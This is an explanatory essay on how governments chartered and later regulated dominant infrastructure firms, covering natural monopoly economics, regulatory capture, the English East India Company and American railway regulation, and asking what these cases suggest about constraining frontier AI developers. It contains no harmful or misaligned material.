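# How societies have licensed and later reined in dominant infrastructure firms, and what could constrain frontier AI developers

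## What a licensed dominant firm is granted and what it owes

An infrastructure firm, such as a railway, an electricity supplier or a telephone network, provides a service that many other activities depend on and that is hard to replace. Governments have often let one such firm, or a few, serve a whole territory in return for serving everybody, keeping prices within limits, or paying the treasury a share.

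Such bargains are much older than electricity. Medieval craft guilds controlled who could work in a trade, and in exchange their members had to serve anyone who asked, at a reasonable price. The phrases "common carrier" and "common innkeeper" come from that duty. Joskow (2007), in *Regulation of Natural Monopoly*, traces the practice from the guilds to the royal charters that the French crown began issuing to trading companies in the sixteenth century, and then to the American regulatory commissions of the twentieth.

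American law schools taught the subject for generations, under names such as "the law of common carriers", "public utilities" and "regulated industries". Most dropped it late in the twentieth century, as faith in markets grew and governments deregulated. Four legal scholars have since revived it as the law of "networks, platforms, and utilities". Ricks, Sitaraman and colleagues (2023), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Networks, Platforms, and Utilities*, distinguish it from antitrust law, which protects competition between firms. Their field mostly covers industries where competition does too little, and where public control extends to which services a firm offers, whom it serves and what it charges. American antitrust law alone could not impose such control, because merely having a monopoly does not violate it.

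No fixed test settles which firms count as public utilities. *AI as a Public Utility* (Sitaraman, 2026) describes a family resemblance among them, and they have included banks, grain elevators, slaughterhouses and blacksmiths who shod horses. People relied on these businesses in order to do other things, and something limited how well competition worked.

### Why one firm ends up with the market

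Suppose a town of 10,000 households wants piped water (the figures are invented). The loan for laying the pipes costs $1 million a year to repay, however many houses they serve. Pumping and treating the water costs another $20 a year per household. One company serving the whole town spends $1.2 million a year, or $120 per household. If two companies each lay a full set of pipes and each win half the town, each spends $1.1 million a year, and the households have to cover $2.2 million, or $220 each.

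The town is a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two or more could. In symbols, C(Q) < C(q₁) + C(q₂), where C is the cost of producing a given quantity and q₁ and q₂ are any two firms' outputs that add up to Q. The same must hold when more than two firms divide the output.

A cost advantage does not by itself let the company overcharge. If a rival could rent pipes by the month and then return them, it could undercut any price above $120, and that threat would hold the company to $120 without a regulator. Economists call such a market contestable. Joskow regards the idea as mostly a diversion, because the money spent on real pipes, tracks and wires is sunk, meaning nobody can recover it by moving them or selling them for another use. If a rival did lay a second set of pipes, each company would gain by taking any customer who paid more than $20, and prices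 could fall far below what either needs to repay its loan. Knowing this, the rival stays away, and the company can charge $200 and clear $800,000 a year. Joskow argues that regulating prices on these grounds requires both large economies of scale and long-lived sunk costs that make up much of the total. Even then, he would compare the imperfect market with the imperfect regulation likely to replace it.

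Customers can also concentrate a market by following one another. A telephone is worth more to its owner when more people have one. An operating system is worth more when more people use it, because software makers write for the popular system. Economists call these gains network effects. *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 2004) explains that they tip a market toward one network because buyers join the one they expect to win, which makes it win. Early buyers therefore influence the outcome more than later ones, and a better product that arrives late may not attract enough buyers to compete.

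Customers also face switching costs. Staff who know one software package have to learn its replacement, and a customer who changes banks has to move every payment. Sellers respond by charging low prices to new customers and high prices to those who can't easily leave. In most theoretical models, switching costs raise profits overall, though Klemperer found little convincing evidence of this beyond a few laboratory experiments.

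The right remedy depends on why a firm is dominant. A second set of water pipes wastes $1 million a year, but two telephone companies that connect each other's calls waste much less, and their customers still get the full benefit of the larger network. Klemperer therefore recommends a cautious presumption in favour of making rival products compatible where network effects are strong.

### The tools

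Governments set and change the terms of a bargain with a fairly small set of tools.

| Tool | What it means | In the invented water town |
|---|---|---|
| Charter, franchise or licence | A grant of permission to operate, often exclusive, with conditions and sometimes an end date | Only this company may lay pipes for 30 years, and it must reach every street |
| Rate regulation | A public body sets or caps the prices a firm may charge | The council caps the yearly bill at $120 |
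| Common-carrier duty | The firm must serve all comers on reasonable terms without unjust discrimination | The company may not refuse a brewery, or charge it more than the brewery next door |
| Structural separation | The owner of a network may not also compete in the businesses that depend on it | The company may not own a brewery |
| Breakup (divestiture) | A court or legislature orders a firm to split or to sell parts of itself | The company must sell the brewery it already owns |
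| Nationalisation | The state takes over ownership or, for a time, operation of a firm | The town buys the company, or runs the pumps during a drought |

A price cap has to fall between the cost of serving one more household and the price that covers all the company's costs. If one more household costs $20 to serve, a company that charges $20 never repays its loan. At $120 it covers all its costs and earns nothing extra. Regulators aim for profits just high enough to keep a private firm investing, and American commissions set them with a formula based on the firm's own costs. This is difficult because the firm knows its costs better than the regulators do.

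The state could instead make companies compete for the licence. In 1968 the economist Harold Demsetz proposed auctioning a monopoly franchise to whichever bidder offered to charge customers the lowest price. American cities had awarded many gas, water and electricity franchises through some kind of bidding in the late nineteenth century. Many of the contracts broke down because technology and costs changed, the contracts had no workable terms for adjusting prices or quality, and some officials were corrupt. Reformers moved regulation to expert state commissions, beginning in earnest with New York and Wisconsin in 1907, and by 1920 more than two-thirds of the states had one. Auctions work better for services such as rubbish collection, because a company that loses the contract can use its trucks in another town.

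Outside the United States, governments usually owned infrastructure firms. State companies long dominated electricity, gas and telephones in much of Europe, Latin America and Asia, whereas Joskow put the public share of American electricity at roughly a fifth.

### Why both sides want a bargain

A company that borrows to lay pipes needs decades to repay the loan, so it wants a promise that the rules will not change and, ideally, that nobody else may lay pipes. Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) lists four things an industry can seek from the state: cash subsidies, control over the entry of rivals, help against substitute products, and price-fixing. He thought control of entry was usually worth more than cash, because newcomers soon arrive to share a subsidy. His example was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and had not let any new major carrier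 start since it was created in 1938.

Governments have their own reasons for licensing dominant firms. A charter can draw private money into works that a ruler wants built but would rather not pay for. Licences bring in fees, and selling a state utility can cover a budget shortfall. Licence conditions also give officials a say over who gets service and at what price. Sitaraman adds that many of these rules protect one business from another, such as a shipper from a railway, and that some exist to speed up construction. Critics can therefore see the same rules as either a restraint on monopoly or a favour to it.

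### When the state squeezes the firm

Once a water company has laid its pipes, the town has more bargaining power than the company. Suppose a new council caps the bill at $30, so that the company takes in $300,000 a year and spends $200,000 on pumping. The company also owes $1 million a year on its loan, whether or not it operates. It keeps running because the remaining $100,000 helps repay the loan, but it falls $900,000 short every year. The cap pleases voters, but the next water company will find it hard to borrow.

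*Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), by the economist Raymond Vernon, described this pattern between multinational companies and the countries where they invest, and his model became known as the obsolescing bargain. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) sets out its steps. A company planning a mine can at first choose among countries, so the government offers generous terms. Once the company has built the mine, it can't move it, which gives the government leverage. Profits turn out larger than anyone expected, local firms learn the trade, and the government raises taxes or takes the mine.

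The wave of nationalisations in the early 1970s fitted the model, though not uniformly. When Chile nationalised its copper mines in 1971, the American company Kennecott, which had built alliances inside and outside the country, won nearly full compensation, while Anaconda, which had no local allies, got none. The pattern was much weaker in manufacturing, because factories are smaller and easier to move, and a firm that keeps bringing new technology gives the government a reason to keep its word. Eden and her co-authors report that by 2004 most scholars of international business thought such bargains had seldom obsolesced.

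Utilities are more exposed than factories because their assets cannot move and their customers are local voters who like low bills. *Institutions and Regulatory Commitment in Utilities Privatization* (Spiller, 1992) describes two cases in which investment stopped or nearly stopped as a licence neared its end. After independence in 1962, Jamaica's government told the Jamaica Telephone Company that it wanted to renegotiate a licence due to expire in 1966 and would allow no more price rises. The parent company stopped investing. In La Paz, the electricity company and the city were due to begin renewal talks in 1984, but the licence ran out in 1990 without a replacement, and by then the company had almost stopped building. Where investors expect this treatment, they stay away, and the state ends up owning the utility by default.

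Regulatory commitment is the state's ability to bind itself so that investors believe its promises. Levy and Spiller (1994), in *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment*, compared telephone regulation in Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom, and found that different procedures could work as long as something restrained arbitrary action by officials. An independent court can provide that restraint, as can a detailed licence that the government cannot change alone. Rigid terms leave the regulator less room to respond to a new technology, and they can also be too generous to last. Jamaica later privatised its telephones with a very high assured return and a long monopoly, and Spiller warned that this might tempt a future government to reopen the deal.

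### When the firm wins over or outgrows its overseer

Stigler saw the opposite danger as normal. He argued that, as a rule, industries acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, because a rule that costs each household a few dollars a year can be worth millions to a company. The household ignores the rule while the company pays for lobbying and campaigns. As evidence, he used the weight limits that American states put on trucks in the early 1930s. Limits tended to be stricter where railway hauls were short, which is where trucks competed hardest with trains. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station and 7,000 if it served two or more.

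Scholars now call this regulatory capture, though Stigler's article doesn't use the phrase. Carrigan and Coglianese discuss objections to his theory in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. Thinly populated states have long railway hauls but also fewer people for a heavy truck to endanger, so legislators who cared only about safety might have produced the same pattern. Within a decade of the article, the United States had begun to deregulate airlines, trucking, telecommunications and natural gas, which is hard to explain if regulated firms always get the barriers they want. The evidence better supports treating capture as a common risk to look for case by case than Stigler's claim that it happens "as a rule".

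A firm can also escape oversight by growing. American gas and electricity companies each started with a franchise from one city. They merged and built bigger plants until they served many towns, some of them in more than one state, and no single city council could control them.

Dependence can have the same effect. Mexico's government had the most leverage over foreign carmakers before they entered, when they wanted access to its market. The carmakers' power grew after they had tied themselves to local suppliers and dealers, the reverse of what Vernon's model predicts. Both outcomes make sense if leverage goes to whichever side would lose less by walking away. For the state, that depends on its fallback, meaning what it could do if the firm refused its terms and how much it would lose by doing so. A town that could run the pumps itself tomorrow has a stronger fallback than one whose only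 water engineers work for the company.

### Why the question has reached AI

Frontier AI developers build the most capable general-purpose AI models, and many other businesses now rely on those models. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, foresees a future in which "intelligence is a utility like electricity or water". In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) stress that models are expensive to train and that few firms supply the chips and cloud computing they need. They want governments to use several of the tools described above. People still disagree about how hard an AI model is to replace compared with a water main.

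We can compare a trading company of 1600 with an AI company of 2026 by asking five questions: what the state granted the firm, what the firm owed in return, how the firm gained leverage over its overseers, how the state responded, and what resulted.

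## The English East India Company, 1600 to 1874

In 1600 Queen Elizabeth I granted a company of London merchants a monopoly over English trade with every coast between the Cape of Good Hope and the Straits of Magellan, an area that included most of Asia. Two centuries later the English East India Company was collecting taxes, running courts and commanding an army larger than Britain's. Parliament took these powers back one at a time, and the Company closed in 1874.

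### A monopoly the Crown could reopen

The Company gave the Crown customs duties and a share of the ships it captured, and defended English trade in Asia against other Europeans. In return the merchants expected monopoly profits. Bogart (2017) shows in *The East Indian Monopoly and the Transition from Limited Access in England* that the Crown's promise of a monopoly was weak, because the monarch could cancel the charter on two years' notice. The early Stuart kings licensed rivals rather than cancel the charter. James I let Sir Edward Michelborne trade in the Company's territory in 1604. In 1617 he chartered a Scottish East India Company, and the English company then had to help buy out its promoters. Charles I backed another rival in 1635 and received £10,000 of its stock.

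Rulers short of money also made the Company lend to them. In 1641 Charles I took its pepper, worth £63,283, as a forced loan, and the Company recovered only about half. It received clearer promises in return for later payments.

| Year | What the Company paid | What it got |
|---|---|---|
| 1655 | Loan of £50,000 to Oliver Cromwell's government, which the restored monarchy cancelled | A charter in 1657, which the monarchy also cancelled |
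| 1676–78 | Loans of £150,000 to Charles II | A charter confirming its privileges |
| 1708 | Loan of £1.2 million without interest | Monopoly until at least 1726 |
| 1730 | £200,000, and lower interest on the £3.2 million the state owed it | Monopoly until at least 1769 |
| 1744 | Loan of £1 million at 3 per cent | Monopoly until at least 1780 |

In the 1690s the government nearly replaced the Company. William III needed money for a war with France, and a rival syndicate offered £2 million at 8 per cent in return for the trade. The Company bid far less, £500,000 according to Bogart and £700,000 according to Ilbert's legal history *Government of India* (1898). Parliament took the larger sum and chartered the rival in 1698. The competition had raised the price of the monopoly, but the rival could not run the trade by itself. The old Company had the ships, the forts and the experience, and it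 had quietly bought £315,000 of its rival's £2 million capital. The two soon agreed to merge, and by 1709 England again had one East India monopoly.

After 1744 the state no longer changed the Company's trading privileges early, but waited until their terms ran out. Bogart attributes this to calmer party politics and better public finance. Once the Treasury could sell 3 per cent annuities to the general public, it no longer needed emergency loans from the Company, which made it easier for the government to keep to the agreed terms. It asked the Company for no such loans during the Seven Years' War of 1756 to 1763.

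### From trade to taxation

The charters had always allowed more than trade. By 1683 the Company could build forts, judge its own people, coin money, raise troops and make war on non-Christian rulers, although the Crown reserved the right to step in. In 1689 its directors wrote that revenue, as much as trade, must "make us a nation in India".

The nawab who ruled Bengal captured the Company's settlement at Calcutta in 1756. Robert Clive, a Company commander, retook it and defeated him at Plassey in June 1757. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted the Company the *diwani*, the right to collect the taxes of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. The Company took the revenue and controlled the army, but left a puppet nawab responsible for criminal justice. It was now taxing some 10 million people, about twice the population of England.

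The Company's employees grew rich first. A parliamentary committee later counted £5.9 million in gifts that Indian princes and others in Bengal gave between 1757 and 1766, not including what Clive received after Plassey. Shareholders pushed the yearly dividend from 6 per cent to 10 and then 12½, over the directors' objections. Ministers wanted a share for the state, and in 1767 Parliament let the Company keep its conquests and their revenue for two years in exchange for £400,000 a year. Parliament also capped the dividend at 10 per cent.

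A five-year deal followed in 1769 on similar terms, with a looser cap on the dividend. If the dividend fell below 10 per cent, the Company's payment to the state would fall too. This gave the state a financial reason to want high profits from Bengal, even though it was also the Company's overseer.

### The bailout of 1773

Both deals assumed that the Company was making enormous profits. Ilbert calls the assumption "entirely false". The Company owed more than £6 million, kept an army of about 30,000 and paid about £1 million a year in tributes and pensions to Indian rulers. It lost a war in southern India in 1769, and famine struck Bengal in 1770. Ilbert says the famine killed more than a third of the population, while the historian William Dalrymple puts the toll at perhaps a fifth in *How the world's most powerful company was dismantled* (DT Next, 2026 reprint). The directors kept paying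 dividends of 12 per cent or more.

A banking panic hit London in June 1772. In July the Company's directors admitted that they were £1,293,000 short of what they had to pay over the next three months. In August the chairman and his deputy told the prime minister, Lord North, that only a public loan of at least £1 million could save the Company. In December Parliament stopped the Company from sending its own team of supervisors to India, on the ground that the Company could not afford them.

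North's price came in two Acts in 1773. One lent £1.4 million at 4 per cent and postponed a £400,000 debt to the state. Until the Company repaid the loan it could pay no dividend above 6 per cent, and then none above 7 per cent until it had cut its bond debt to £1.5 million. It also had to show its accounts to the Treasury every six months. (Some histories give £1.5 million as the size of the loan, but Ilbert, who summarises the Act's terms, and Bogart both give £1.4 million.)

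The other was the Regulating Act, in which Parliament declared that the charters had lacked "sufficient force and efficacy to prevent various abuses" (*Regulating Act*, reproduced by Fordham University). It put Bengal under a governor-general and four counsellors named in the Act. For five years only the king could remove them, and only if the directors asked. The Crown would appoint the judges of a new supreme court at Calcutta. Officials could no longer accept presents from Indian rulers, and the directors had to send ministers copies of the letters they received about revenue, government and war.

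The directors fought hardest over the appointments. Letters to India and back took ten months, so whoever held office there could start a war and make peace before London heard of it. The directors petitioned against North's plans as an attack on their "sacred rights". In May 1773 the House of Commons resolved that territory won by force or treaty belonged to the state. The Company replied that it would rather go without the loan than accept the terms.

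North nevertheless didn't press the question of who owned Bengal, and he kept the trading monopoly because Indian revenue reached Britain through it. The first governor-general was Warren Hastings, the Company's own governor of Bengal, and after five years the power to fill the posts would return to the Company. Many legislators also held Company stock. Dalrymple puts the share of the House of Commons at around 40 per cent, though *Outsourcing the final frontier* (Marcuzzi and Terzi, 2026), citing his earlier book, puts it at nearly a quarter.

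The government wanted the Company to earn back the loan. The Tea Act of 1773 let the Company ship its unsold tea straight to the American colonies, where it undercut local merchants. Colonists in Boston threw Company tea into the harbour that December.

### Did the Company think it was a state?

*Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* (2022), by the political scientist Swati Srivastava, traces how the Company's claims to sovereignty changed. Srivastava used the minutes of all 16,740 meetings of directors and shareholders between 1678 and 1795. She looked for agenda items about the Company's sovereignty, meaning its authority to govern, tax and make war. Because the directors seldom used the word "sovereignty", she also counted broad claims about their "rights".

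Srivastava counted the directors' meetings from 1750 to 1775 and found that they increased around peace agreements with European rivals, again after the tax grant of 1765, and most of all in 1773. In a 1698 petition, the directors had defended their "rights, privileges, and inheritances" against a competitor, but in petitions from the 1770s they dropped "privileges" and "inheritances." She concludes that the directors came, through conquest and peacemaking, to treat their powers as their own rather than as lent by the Crown, and that Parliament tightened its control partly in response.

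The wording of the petitions is good evidence that the directors made a bolder claim when Parliament threatened them, but weaker evidence of what they believed. The peak came in 1773, when Parliament was rewriting the Company's powers and the directors would have discussed them anyway. "Rights" can also mean ordinary legal rights under a charter, and Srivastava accepts that the directors still appealed to theirs. The letter of 1689 also shows that the ambition was not new.

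The claim mattered in practice, whatever the directors believed, because a firm can lose a privilege when its term ends, but the state has to justify taking away a property right.

### The Board of Control and the trial of Hastings

The Regulating Act worked badly. Three of the four counsellors arrived from England and voted together against Hastings, so he could not control his own government until one of them died in 1776. The Act also did not say whether the council or the supreme court had final authority, and the two quarrelled until Parliament sided with the council in 1781.

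London had little more control than before. In 1782 the House of Commons called for Hastings's recall. The directors agreed, but the shareholders overruled them and he stayed. The next year the minister Charles James Fox proposed to replace the directors with seven commissioners named by Parliament, who would hire and fire everyone in the Company's service. His opponents said he wanted the jobs for his friends. The Company and King George III worked together against the bill, the House of Lords rejected it, and the government fell.

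William Pitt, the next prime minister, took a similar amount of control but let the Company keep choosing most of its officials. Pitt's India Act of 1784 created a Board of Control of six commissioners, two of them senior ministers. The Board could read all the Company's papers, rewrite the directors' instructions on government, war and revenue, and send its own instructions if the directors delayed. Shareholders could no longer overturn a decision that the Board had approved. The directors continued to run the trade. This double government lasted in substance until 1858.

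Hastings came home in 1785, and the House of Commons impeached him for his conduct in India. Edmund Burke led the prosecution in a trial before the House of Lords that ran from 1788 to 1795. Burke argued that the Company held only the powers Parliament had delegated to it. Hastings had claimed that his powers over the territory of Benares came from Mughal law, not from any British Act. The Lords acquitted him. Srivastava thinks the trial still helped establish that the Company answered to Parliament. The trial certainly publicised the Company's abuses, but its separate effect is hard to measure because the Board of Control was already four years old when it opened.

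### How the monopolies ended

The Company kept its trading monopoly at each renewal until 1813. During talks on the 1793 renewal, Manchester cotton manufacturers and Liverpool merchants lobbied for the right to export to India. They got only a promise that the Company would carry 3,000 tons of British goods a year. Britain expected war with France and wanted the Company's help in defending India. Bogart counts 69 members of Parliament as representing the Company after the 1790 election. Of these, 51 per cent sided with the government, enough to cause Pitt trouble if they withdrew their support.

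Twenty years later Parliament opened the India trade to everyone. Bogart gives four reasons, among them that officials had come to believe in free trade, that the manufacturing towns had grown, and that the campaign against the monopoly had sent Parliament 130 petitions.

Duties on the Company's non-tea goods, which came mainly from India, fell from about 4 per cent of government revenue in 1790 to 0.2 per cent in 1810, while tea from China supplied 4.5 per cent. The government gave up the India monopoly, which no longer brought in much money, and kept the China monopoly until 1833.

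The remaining reason was a chance event, the assassination of the prime minister, Spencer Perceval, in May 1812. In April the Company had 89 members in the Commons, and 57 per cent of them backed his government. After an election in October it had 87, but only 28 per cent supported the new government. Between the end of May 1812 and the end of March 1813 the Company's shares fell nearly 6.4 per cent relative to the Bank of England's.

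These figures fit the idea that lost connections hurt the Company, but they come from a single renewal, and investors may have been reacting to the petitions as well as the politics. The customs figures explain more, including why Parliament ended one monopoly and kept the other. The Company's weakness in the Commons cannot explain that alone.

When its China monopoly ended in 1833, the Company stopped trading and administered territory on the state's behalf. A major uprising began in 1857, and in 1858, eighty-five years after the Regulating Act, the Crown took over the government of India and the Company's army. What remained of the Company was dissolved in 1874.

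### What expiry dates and the loan each achieved

Ilbert's *Historical Introduction* points out that the Company's charter came up for renewal every twenty years from 1793 to 1853. Because each grant had an end date, Parliament could withdraw a privilege without breaking a promise. Opponents also knew when to organise. Those in Manchester and Liverpool lost the argument in the 1790s and came back better prepared for the 1813 renewal.

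The charter's expiry date did not strengthen the state's position when renewal came due. In the late 1770s, with a war in America to pay for, North asked the Company for a loan of £2 million in return for renewing the charter, and then for £1.4 million. The directors refused both. North threatened to end the charter, but Britain needed the Company to hold India against France. In 1781 he settled for a share of future profits and a single payment of £400,000, which the Company did not pay in full. Expiry dates can also discourage investment, as Spiller found with the Jamaican telephone company.

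The loan of 1773 gave the state much more leverage, because the Company needed the money within months. North used it to get an official named by Parliament, access to the Company's letters and a cap on dividends. The cap ended when the Company repaid the loan in 1777, but the supervision continued, and Pitt built on it in 1784. A lender who wants lasting control therefore does better to ask for changes in who makes decisions than for limits on payouts.

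Neither device gave anything to the people of Bengal, whose taxes paid for the arrangement. The Company, its shareholders and the British state bargained over that revenue, and Indian taxpayers had no vote and no part in the negotiations. The supreme court gave Indians a limited way to challenge the Company's officers. In a case from Patna, an Indian plaintiff won heavy damages against officers who had sat as judges in a local dispute. In 1781 Parliament barred such suits, took tax collection out of the court's reach and ordered the release of the Patna defendants from prison, provided that the Company's government guaranteed the damages while the defendants appealed. The Crown took over from the Company in 1858, but by Dalrymple's account the economic exploitation went on much as before.

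### The comparison with technology companies

Dalrymple's essay, which first appeared in *The New York Times* in August 2026, presents the Company as a precedent for today's technology giants. He points out that SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, launches about three-quarters of everything that goes into orbit. In 2022 Musk declined to provide satellite internet coverage near Crimea, reportedly frustrating a Ukrainian drone operation. Dalrymple compares this with the Company's directors deciding which Indian ruler to fight. He adds that the biggest technology firms have roughly one lobbyist for every two members of Congress. His main warning is that once a firm's solvency becomes a public interest, its home government starts to legislate on its behalf, as Britain did with the Tea Act. He concludes that states can control such firms and that today's governments lack only the nerve to do so.

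The comparison fails on the use of force. The Company taxed people who could not take their custom elsewhere and held them with soldiers, which no technology company does. Dalrymple himself once called modern corporations "tame beasts" beside the militarised Company, in a line that History News Network quotes from a review of his earlier book. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American free-market think tank, draws the opposite lesson. Its *America Doesn’t Need a New East India Company* (2026) blames many of the Company's vices on its position as an arm of the British state, and warns that public stakes in AI firms would mix corporate and state roles in the same way.

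That reading fits the monopoly and the bailout better than it fits the conquest. In the Institute's own account, Clive took the tax rights of Bengal with no mandate from the directors, let alone from Parliament. The state became a partner in Bengal only afterward, when there was revenue to share.

Marcuzzi and Terzi, who compare the Company with SpaceX, reply that it was hard to control because the state depended on it and feared that restraining it would help a foreign rival (France, in 1781 and 1793), not because of its conquests. Both conditions can arise without subject peoples, and they think the same pressures could apply to AI. *The Invisible Charter* (2026) applies the comparison to frontier AI laboratories, arguing that countries that cannot audit, copy or refuse the laboratories' models will gradually become dependent on them.

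The case is useful on this narrower ground, but there is one large difference in the tools for control. Parliament could let a monopoly lapse because it had granted it. Most of the power that Dalrymple describes came from markets and technology, so it has no renewal date.

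## American railways and oil pipelines, 1870 to 1920

American governments gave railway companies land and legal powers to get lines built, but seldom set expiry dates like those that regularly brought the East India Company back to Parliament. Between 1850 and 1871 Congress granted the companies about 130 million acres of public land, nearly the area of France. The companies sold the land to settlers or borrowed against it to pay for track across thinly populated country. In return they carried troops and government freight at a discount. The companies that built the first line to the Pacific also received federal loans of $16,000 to $48,000 for each mile of track.

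States issued most railway charters. A charter usually let a company buy land for its track even if the owner did not want to sell, and some railways argued that theirs also gave them a permanent right to set their own fares. When customers complained about those fares, the states needed a basis other than the charters for intervening.

### The complaints

The Wabash, St. Louis and Pacific Railway agreed on the same day to carry two 26,000-pound carloads of freight from Illinois to New York. It charged $39 for the one from Peoria and $65 for the one from Gilman, which was 86 miles closer to New York on the same railway. The U.S. Supreme Court recorded these figures when the dispute reached it in 1886.

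The railway's costs help explain the difference. Most went on track, stations and debt, which it had to pay for regardless of what the trains carried. According to a 2015 article in the Cato Institute's magazine *Regulation*, the economist Frank Taussig reasoned that each kind of traffic would contribute to these shared costs according to the demand for it, so customers who could easily go elsewhere would contribute least. Shippers in a big town could often choose between several lines, while those at a country station usually had one.

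Whether the railway was overcharging Gilman depends on what one more carload from Peoria cost to carry. If it cost $30 (this figure and the next are invented), the $39 charge left $9 towards the cost of the track, and Gilman's shippers might have had to pay even more if the Peoria business had gone to another line. If it cost $45, Gilman's shippers were covering a $6 loss on each Peoria carload. A commentary from Oxford University Press describes the second situation, in which competition pushed long-haul prices below cost and short-haul customers made up the difference. Either way, Gilman merchants had to compete with Peoria merchants who paid less for a longer trip.

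Railways also gave large shippers rebates, secret refunds of part of the published price. A railway had some reason to charge less for full trains every day than for a single car now and then. But it also gave rebates because a large shipper could threaten to move its business, and small competitors couldn't. Railways tried to end the resulting price wars by pooling, which meant dividing the traffic or earnings on a route among themselves.

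### Munn v. Illinois

Farmers organised through the Grange movement, and in the early 1870s Illinois, Iowa, Minnesota and Wisconsin capped what railways and grain elevators could charge. An elevator was a giant warehouse that stored grain and moved it between trains and ships. The Illinois law required the big Chicago elevators to take out a licence and let them charge at most two cents a bushel for up to thirty days' storage, and half a cent for each further fifteen days.

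Ira Munn and George Scott ran a grain elevator that they had built in 1862 with their own money. They did not take out a licence and kept charging the rates that Chicago's elevator operators agreed among themselves every January. A court fined them $100, and they appealed, arguing that Illinois had taken their property without due process of law.

In 1877 the Supreme Court upheld the law in *Munn v. Illinois* by seven votes to two. Chief Justice Morrison Waite borrowed his test from Matthew Hale, a seventeenth-century English judge who had written about property "affected with a public interest". The Court applied the phrase to property whose owner uses it in a way that affects the community at large. The owner can close the business, but has to accept public control while it stays open. Nearly all the grain going east through Chicago had to pass through a few elevators, so the elevators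 met the test. If a legislature set a foolish price, Waite thought the remedy was for voters to replace it.

Justice Stephen Field objected that the government had never given Munn and Scott anything. He accepted that states had long fixed the tolls of ferries and bridges, but said those owners had received a special privilege and agreed to conditions in return. He argued that if being useful to the public were enough to justify price controls, a legislature could set the rent of every house in the country.

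Field and Waite disagreed about when the state could impose duties on a business. Field thought it could do so only in return for a privilege it had granted, while Waite thought public dependence on the business was enough. Waite's view allows the state to regulate a firm that grew powerful without a charter, but his test does not make clear when a useful business becomes subject to regulation.

The Court also ruled on seven other cases that day and upheld state limits on railway rates. The victory did not last long in practice. Gillman, Graber and Whittington note in *Munn v. State of Illinois* that state legislatures had repealed most of the Grange's laws by the late 1870s.

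### Wabash and the Interstate Commerce Act

Illinois had also banned railways from charging as much for a short trip as for a longer one, and it used this law against the Wabash railway over the Gilman carload. In 1886 the Supreme Court decided that the state could regulate a trip wholly within Illinois, such as Cairo to Chicago, but that only Congress could regulate any part of a trip to New York. Justice Samuel Miller, who wrote the opinion, had been in the majority in 1877. He now admitted that the Court had not properly considered journeys through several states in the earlier cases.

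The ruling left long-distance rates with no regulator. Congress had been arguing about railways for nearly twenty years, and vLex's *Interstate Commerce Act* counts more than 150 bills. Congress passed the Interstate Commerce Act in early 1887.

| Section | Rule for railways carrying goods or passengers between states |
|---|---|
| 1 | Charges must be "reasonable and just" |
| 2 | No charging one customer more or less than another for the same service in similar conditions, whether openly or through a rebate |
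| 3 | No undue preference for any person, firm, place or type of goods, and equal treatment of connecting railways, though no duty to share track or stations with them |
| 4 | No charging more in total for a shorter trip than for a longer one that includes it, "under substantially similar circumstances and conditions" |
| 5 | No pooling of traffic or earnings |
| 6 | Publish all rates, display them at every station, charge exactly those rates, and give ten days' notice of any increase |
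| 8 and 10 | Pay damages and legal costs to injured customers, and fines of up to $5,000 for each deliberate offence |

The Act also created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the first major federal regulatory agency. No more than three of its five members could belong to the same party, and none could hold railway shares or bonds. The commission could demand a railway's books, question witnesses and order the railway to stop breaking the law. If the railway refused, the commission had to ask a federal court to enforce the order. The court was supposed to accept the commission's findings of fact unless the railway disproved them.

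The biggest gap was that the commission could reject an unreasonable rate, but the Act did not mention any power to set a new one. A railway told that 50 cents was too much could offer 49, and the customer would have to complain again.

### The courts empty the Act

For about ten years the commission named replacement rates anyway. In 1896, in a case about carriages shipped to Social Circle, Georgia, the Supreme Court remarked that Congress had not given the commission this power. In May 1897 the Court ruled so directly, in a case about freight from Cincinnati and Chicago to southern cities. It held that setting future rates was a job for lawmakers, and that the commission could do it only if Congress had explicitly given it that power.

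Six months later, the Court also weakened the short-haul rule. Railways charged more to carry certain goods to Troy, Alabama, than to carry the same goods through Troy to Montgomery, and the commission ordered them to stop. The Court sided with the railways because Montgomery had competing railways and a river, so circumstances there were not "substantially similar" to those in Troy. Competition was the usual reason for charging less on a longer trip, so this exception left little of the rule in force.

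The courts also let railways bring new evidence on appeal, so the commission's investigations had little effect. The railways won fifteen of the sixteen cases under the Act that reached the Supreme Court by 1905.

In the same years the Court limited how far the states could cut prices. It warned in 1886 that the power to regulate "is not a power to destroy", and in 1890 it told judges to review the reasonableness of state rates, a decision that Gillman and his co-authors regard as practically overruling *Munn*. In *Smyth v. Ames* (1898) it struck down Nebraska's cuts to freight rates inside the state, which averaged almost 30 per cent, and held that a railway was entitled to a fair return on the "fair value" of the property it used to serve the public.

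This protected investors from the squeeze that the hypothetical water company suffered when a new council capped its bills at $30. But fair value was hard to work out. The Court listed several things to consider, including what the railway had cost to build, what it would cost to build now, and the market price of its shares and bonds.

Suppose a railway earns $1 million a year and investors accept a 10 per cent return, so they value it at $10 million. If a state cuts its rates and its earnings fall to $500,000, investors will value it at $5 million. The railway still earns 10 per cent on its market value, so almost any cut would pass a test based on market value. Valuing the railway at the cost of rebuilding it avoids this circularity, but engineers then have to estimate the price of a railway nobody plans to build. Congress ordered a valuation of every railway in 1913, and the work took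 the Interstate Commerce Commission about two decades. The Supreme Court kept the fair-value rule until 1944, when it adopted a looser test.

### What Congress repaired in 1906

Railways wanted an end to rebates, which cost them money, and in 1903 the Elkins Act made it a crime to accept one as well as to give one. The Hepburn Act of 1906 went much further, letting the commission set the highest rate a railway might charge after a complaint and a hearing. Delay had helped railways before 1906, but under the amended law, reproduced in Chest of Books' *The Interstate Commerce Act*, an order could take effect after thirty days. A railway that disobeyed faced a fine of $5,000 a day unless it persuaded a court to suspend the order.

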